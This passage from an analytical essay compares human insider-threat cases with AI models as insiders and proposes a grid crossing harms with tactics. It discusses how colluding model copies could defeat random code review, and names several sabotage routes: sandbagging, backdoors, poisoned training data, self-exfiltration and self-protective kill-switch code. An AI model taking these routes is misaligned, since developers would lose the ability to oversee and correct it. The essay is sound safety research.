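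This comparison cannot show what real developers leave out, because RobotCorp is fictional, its safety case is unfinished, and the researchers wrote it mainly to test a method for showing that decision-makers understand a safety argument. But the safety case identifies disclosure as a weak point independently of the Montes case, and it draws attention to an agent's influence over staff. The human cases include little on that subject apart from Montes's disputed effect on her colleagues and the pressure on XZ's maintainer.

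### Whether human cases say anything about AI

Human cases are relevant only if a method that worked for a person could also work for an AI system. Pistillo and colleagues take the strongest view, calling the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that people pose.

Pistillo and colleagues start from American definitions of insider risk, under which an insider has authorised access and does harm with it, deliberately or not. A model on a classified network has that access, and experiments have shown that models can take harmful actions. The definitions don't require a grudge or even a human mind. An agency loses the same data whether an employee or a model deletes its database. Pistillo and colleagues add that models may pose the greater risk, because agencies already run programmes to catch human insiders, and many of the rules behind those programmes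 refer only to people.

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) also calls the comparison with human insiders "precise". It likens a misaligned agent to an employee who has sincerely adopted a slightly wrong version of the organisation's goals and seems loyal until an unusual situation arises. None of the nine human cases clearly matches this description. Dookhan comes closest, since she put output ahead of accuracy, but she knew she was breaking the rules. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can detect such an agent, but this follows only because it defines the agent as one that behaves correctly in tests.

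Other researchers emphasise the differences between AI and human insiders. In Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, Buck Shlegeris considers insider threats the closest analogy to his work on controlling AI models that may be trying to defeat their safeguards, but his main reservation is that copies of a model are likely to share their motives. If one copy is scheming, the rest may be too, whereas 90% of a large company's employees are very unlikely to be spies.

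Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and it chooses a random colleague to review each code change. When a spy submits a change, the chance that the reviewer is another spy is 4 in 999, or about 0.4%. If both the author and the reviewer are copies of a scheming model, the chance that the reviewer is also scheming could be close to 100%, in which case random review would hardly protect the company at all.

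Shlegeris also thinks developers know less about a model's possible motives and strategies than employers know about those of their staff. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds that AI agents need broad access, as insiders do, but can also act in large numbers, as outside attackers do, which could overwhelm security methods that depend on human labour. Anthropic's researcher with 20 transcripts to read each week already faces something like this problem.

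Some of the differences favour the developer. Shlegeris points out that a company can watch a model constantly, test it with more realistic traps than it could use on employees, and retrain it when procedures change. Employees can also talk to each other outside work. He goes too far when he says that models cannot take actions their developers don't know about, since Anthropic was late to discover internet access in its own tests. Still, the records existed, and no employer has such complete records about its staff.

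Martin and Mercer take a position between these two. They warn against casually attributing human traits to AI, but they think human and AI insiders have some similar characteristics despite very different underlying causes. They compare this with biology, where researchers became wary of treating animals as people and later found that some animals do have complex emotions and social relationships.

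Pistillo and colleagues are mainly concerned with the damage an insider's access makes possible, and Shlegeris with which safeguards would work, so they disagree less than they appear to. Human cases are good evidence about what access makes possible, but poor evidence about how often a model would misuse it or about safeguards that rely on colleagues having different motives.

The human cases have limited bearing on one of Anthropic's arguments. The company thinks a current model is very unlikely to hide its misalignment for months without any intermediate failures that would warn of the danger, partly because of its experience with earlier models that had similar training. Montes spied for 16 years and passed a polygraph, but she is not a good counterexample because the DIA could not draw on experience of training and studying earlier versions of her, as Anthropic can with its models.

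Researchers can also set up exercises in which people behave more like copies. Hubinger proposes a wargame in which a model writes a single plan for many copies of itself. The copies must then carry it out without consulting each other, unless they find a secret way to communicate. To check how hard the exercise is, teams of people would agree on a plan, separate and play the parts of the copies. He suggests that most unprepared teams should fail and some well-prepared ones should succeed. He does not expect anyone to be able to build the full version soon, but even a simple one would be better evidence about coordination between copies than the Akhter brothers' case.

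Human cases of damage triggered by removal are relevant to AI models, even though people and models differ. Lu seems to have acted out of resentment, which a model may not have, but code that fails when an account closes works the same way whoever wrote it. A model might write such code to protect itself or to make sure it could finish a task. Cases of corrupted monitoring records are also relevant, as are cases of disclosure, because disclosure depends on access to secrets. Human cases are relevant to cooperation between an employee and a model too, because one of the insiders is still a person.

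The objection makes collusion more worrying, but it weakens the argument for a separate category for maintenance roles. Siemens depended on Tinley partly because replacing a programmer who knows the system is slow and expensive, whereas an AI developer can give repair work to a different model at any time.

### Crossing outcomes with tactics

A two-part scheme would list the harm to the organisation separately from the method that caused it. In the example below, rows are outcomes and columns are tactics. Anthropic's pathways are in italics, except for the one on other AI developers, which describes a setting.

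| Outcome | Dishonest work on one's own tasks | Interference with colleagues' work | Hidden code or data | Unauthorised copying or disclosure | Open deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False results or records | Massachusetts; *diffuse sandbagging* | Michigan; *targeted sabotage* | | | |
| Wrong decisions | Montes's advice, if slanted; *decision sabotage* | | | | |
| Hidden access or control | | | XZ Utils; Hot Lotto; *code backdoors*; *poisoned training data* | *Self-exfiltration*; *rogue internal deployment* | |
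| Disclosed secrets | | | | Montes's spying | |
| Stopped work or lost systems | | ByteDance | Siemens; Eaton | | Opexus |

The grid includes all nine cases, even those that fit no pathway. The bottom two rows contain five cases and no pathways, which makes the gaps in Anthropic's list easy to see. One square contains self-exfiltration and rogue internal deployment but no human case. Tinley's spreadsheets are now beside Lu's kill switch instead of with sandbagging, which makes sense because both men hid code that later stopped other people from working.

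The grid has no square for collusion, so a developer would still have to consider it when assessing each safeguard. It also leaves out how the insider got the role and what triggered the damage. Adding those as dimensions would make the grid too large to use.

Anthropic's February report already spends about ten pages on eight pathways, or 1.25 pages each. At that rate, assessing all 25 squares would take about 31 pages. A developer could dismiss many of the 16 empty squares in a sentence, but may then overlook a danger that nobody has seen yet.

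The developer could write less by discussing the stakes once for each outcome and the safeguards once for each tactic, which makes ten entries and about 12.5 pages. This works if the strength of a safeguard depends mainly on the tactic. Sometimes it also depends on the outcome, and those combinations would need their own entries. For example, a reviewer might find a kill switch more easily than a subtle security hole, although both are hidden code.

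Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* already separates an AI agent's possible objectives from its tactics, building on a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. The grid above has an unfair advantage over Anthropic's list because its rows and columns come partly from the cases it classifies. A fair test would use sabotage cases that nobody consulted when designing the grid.
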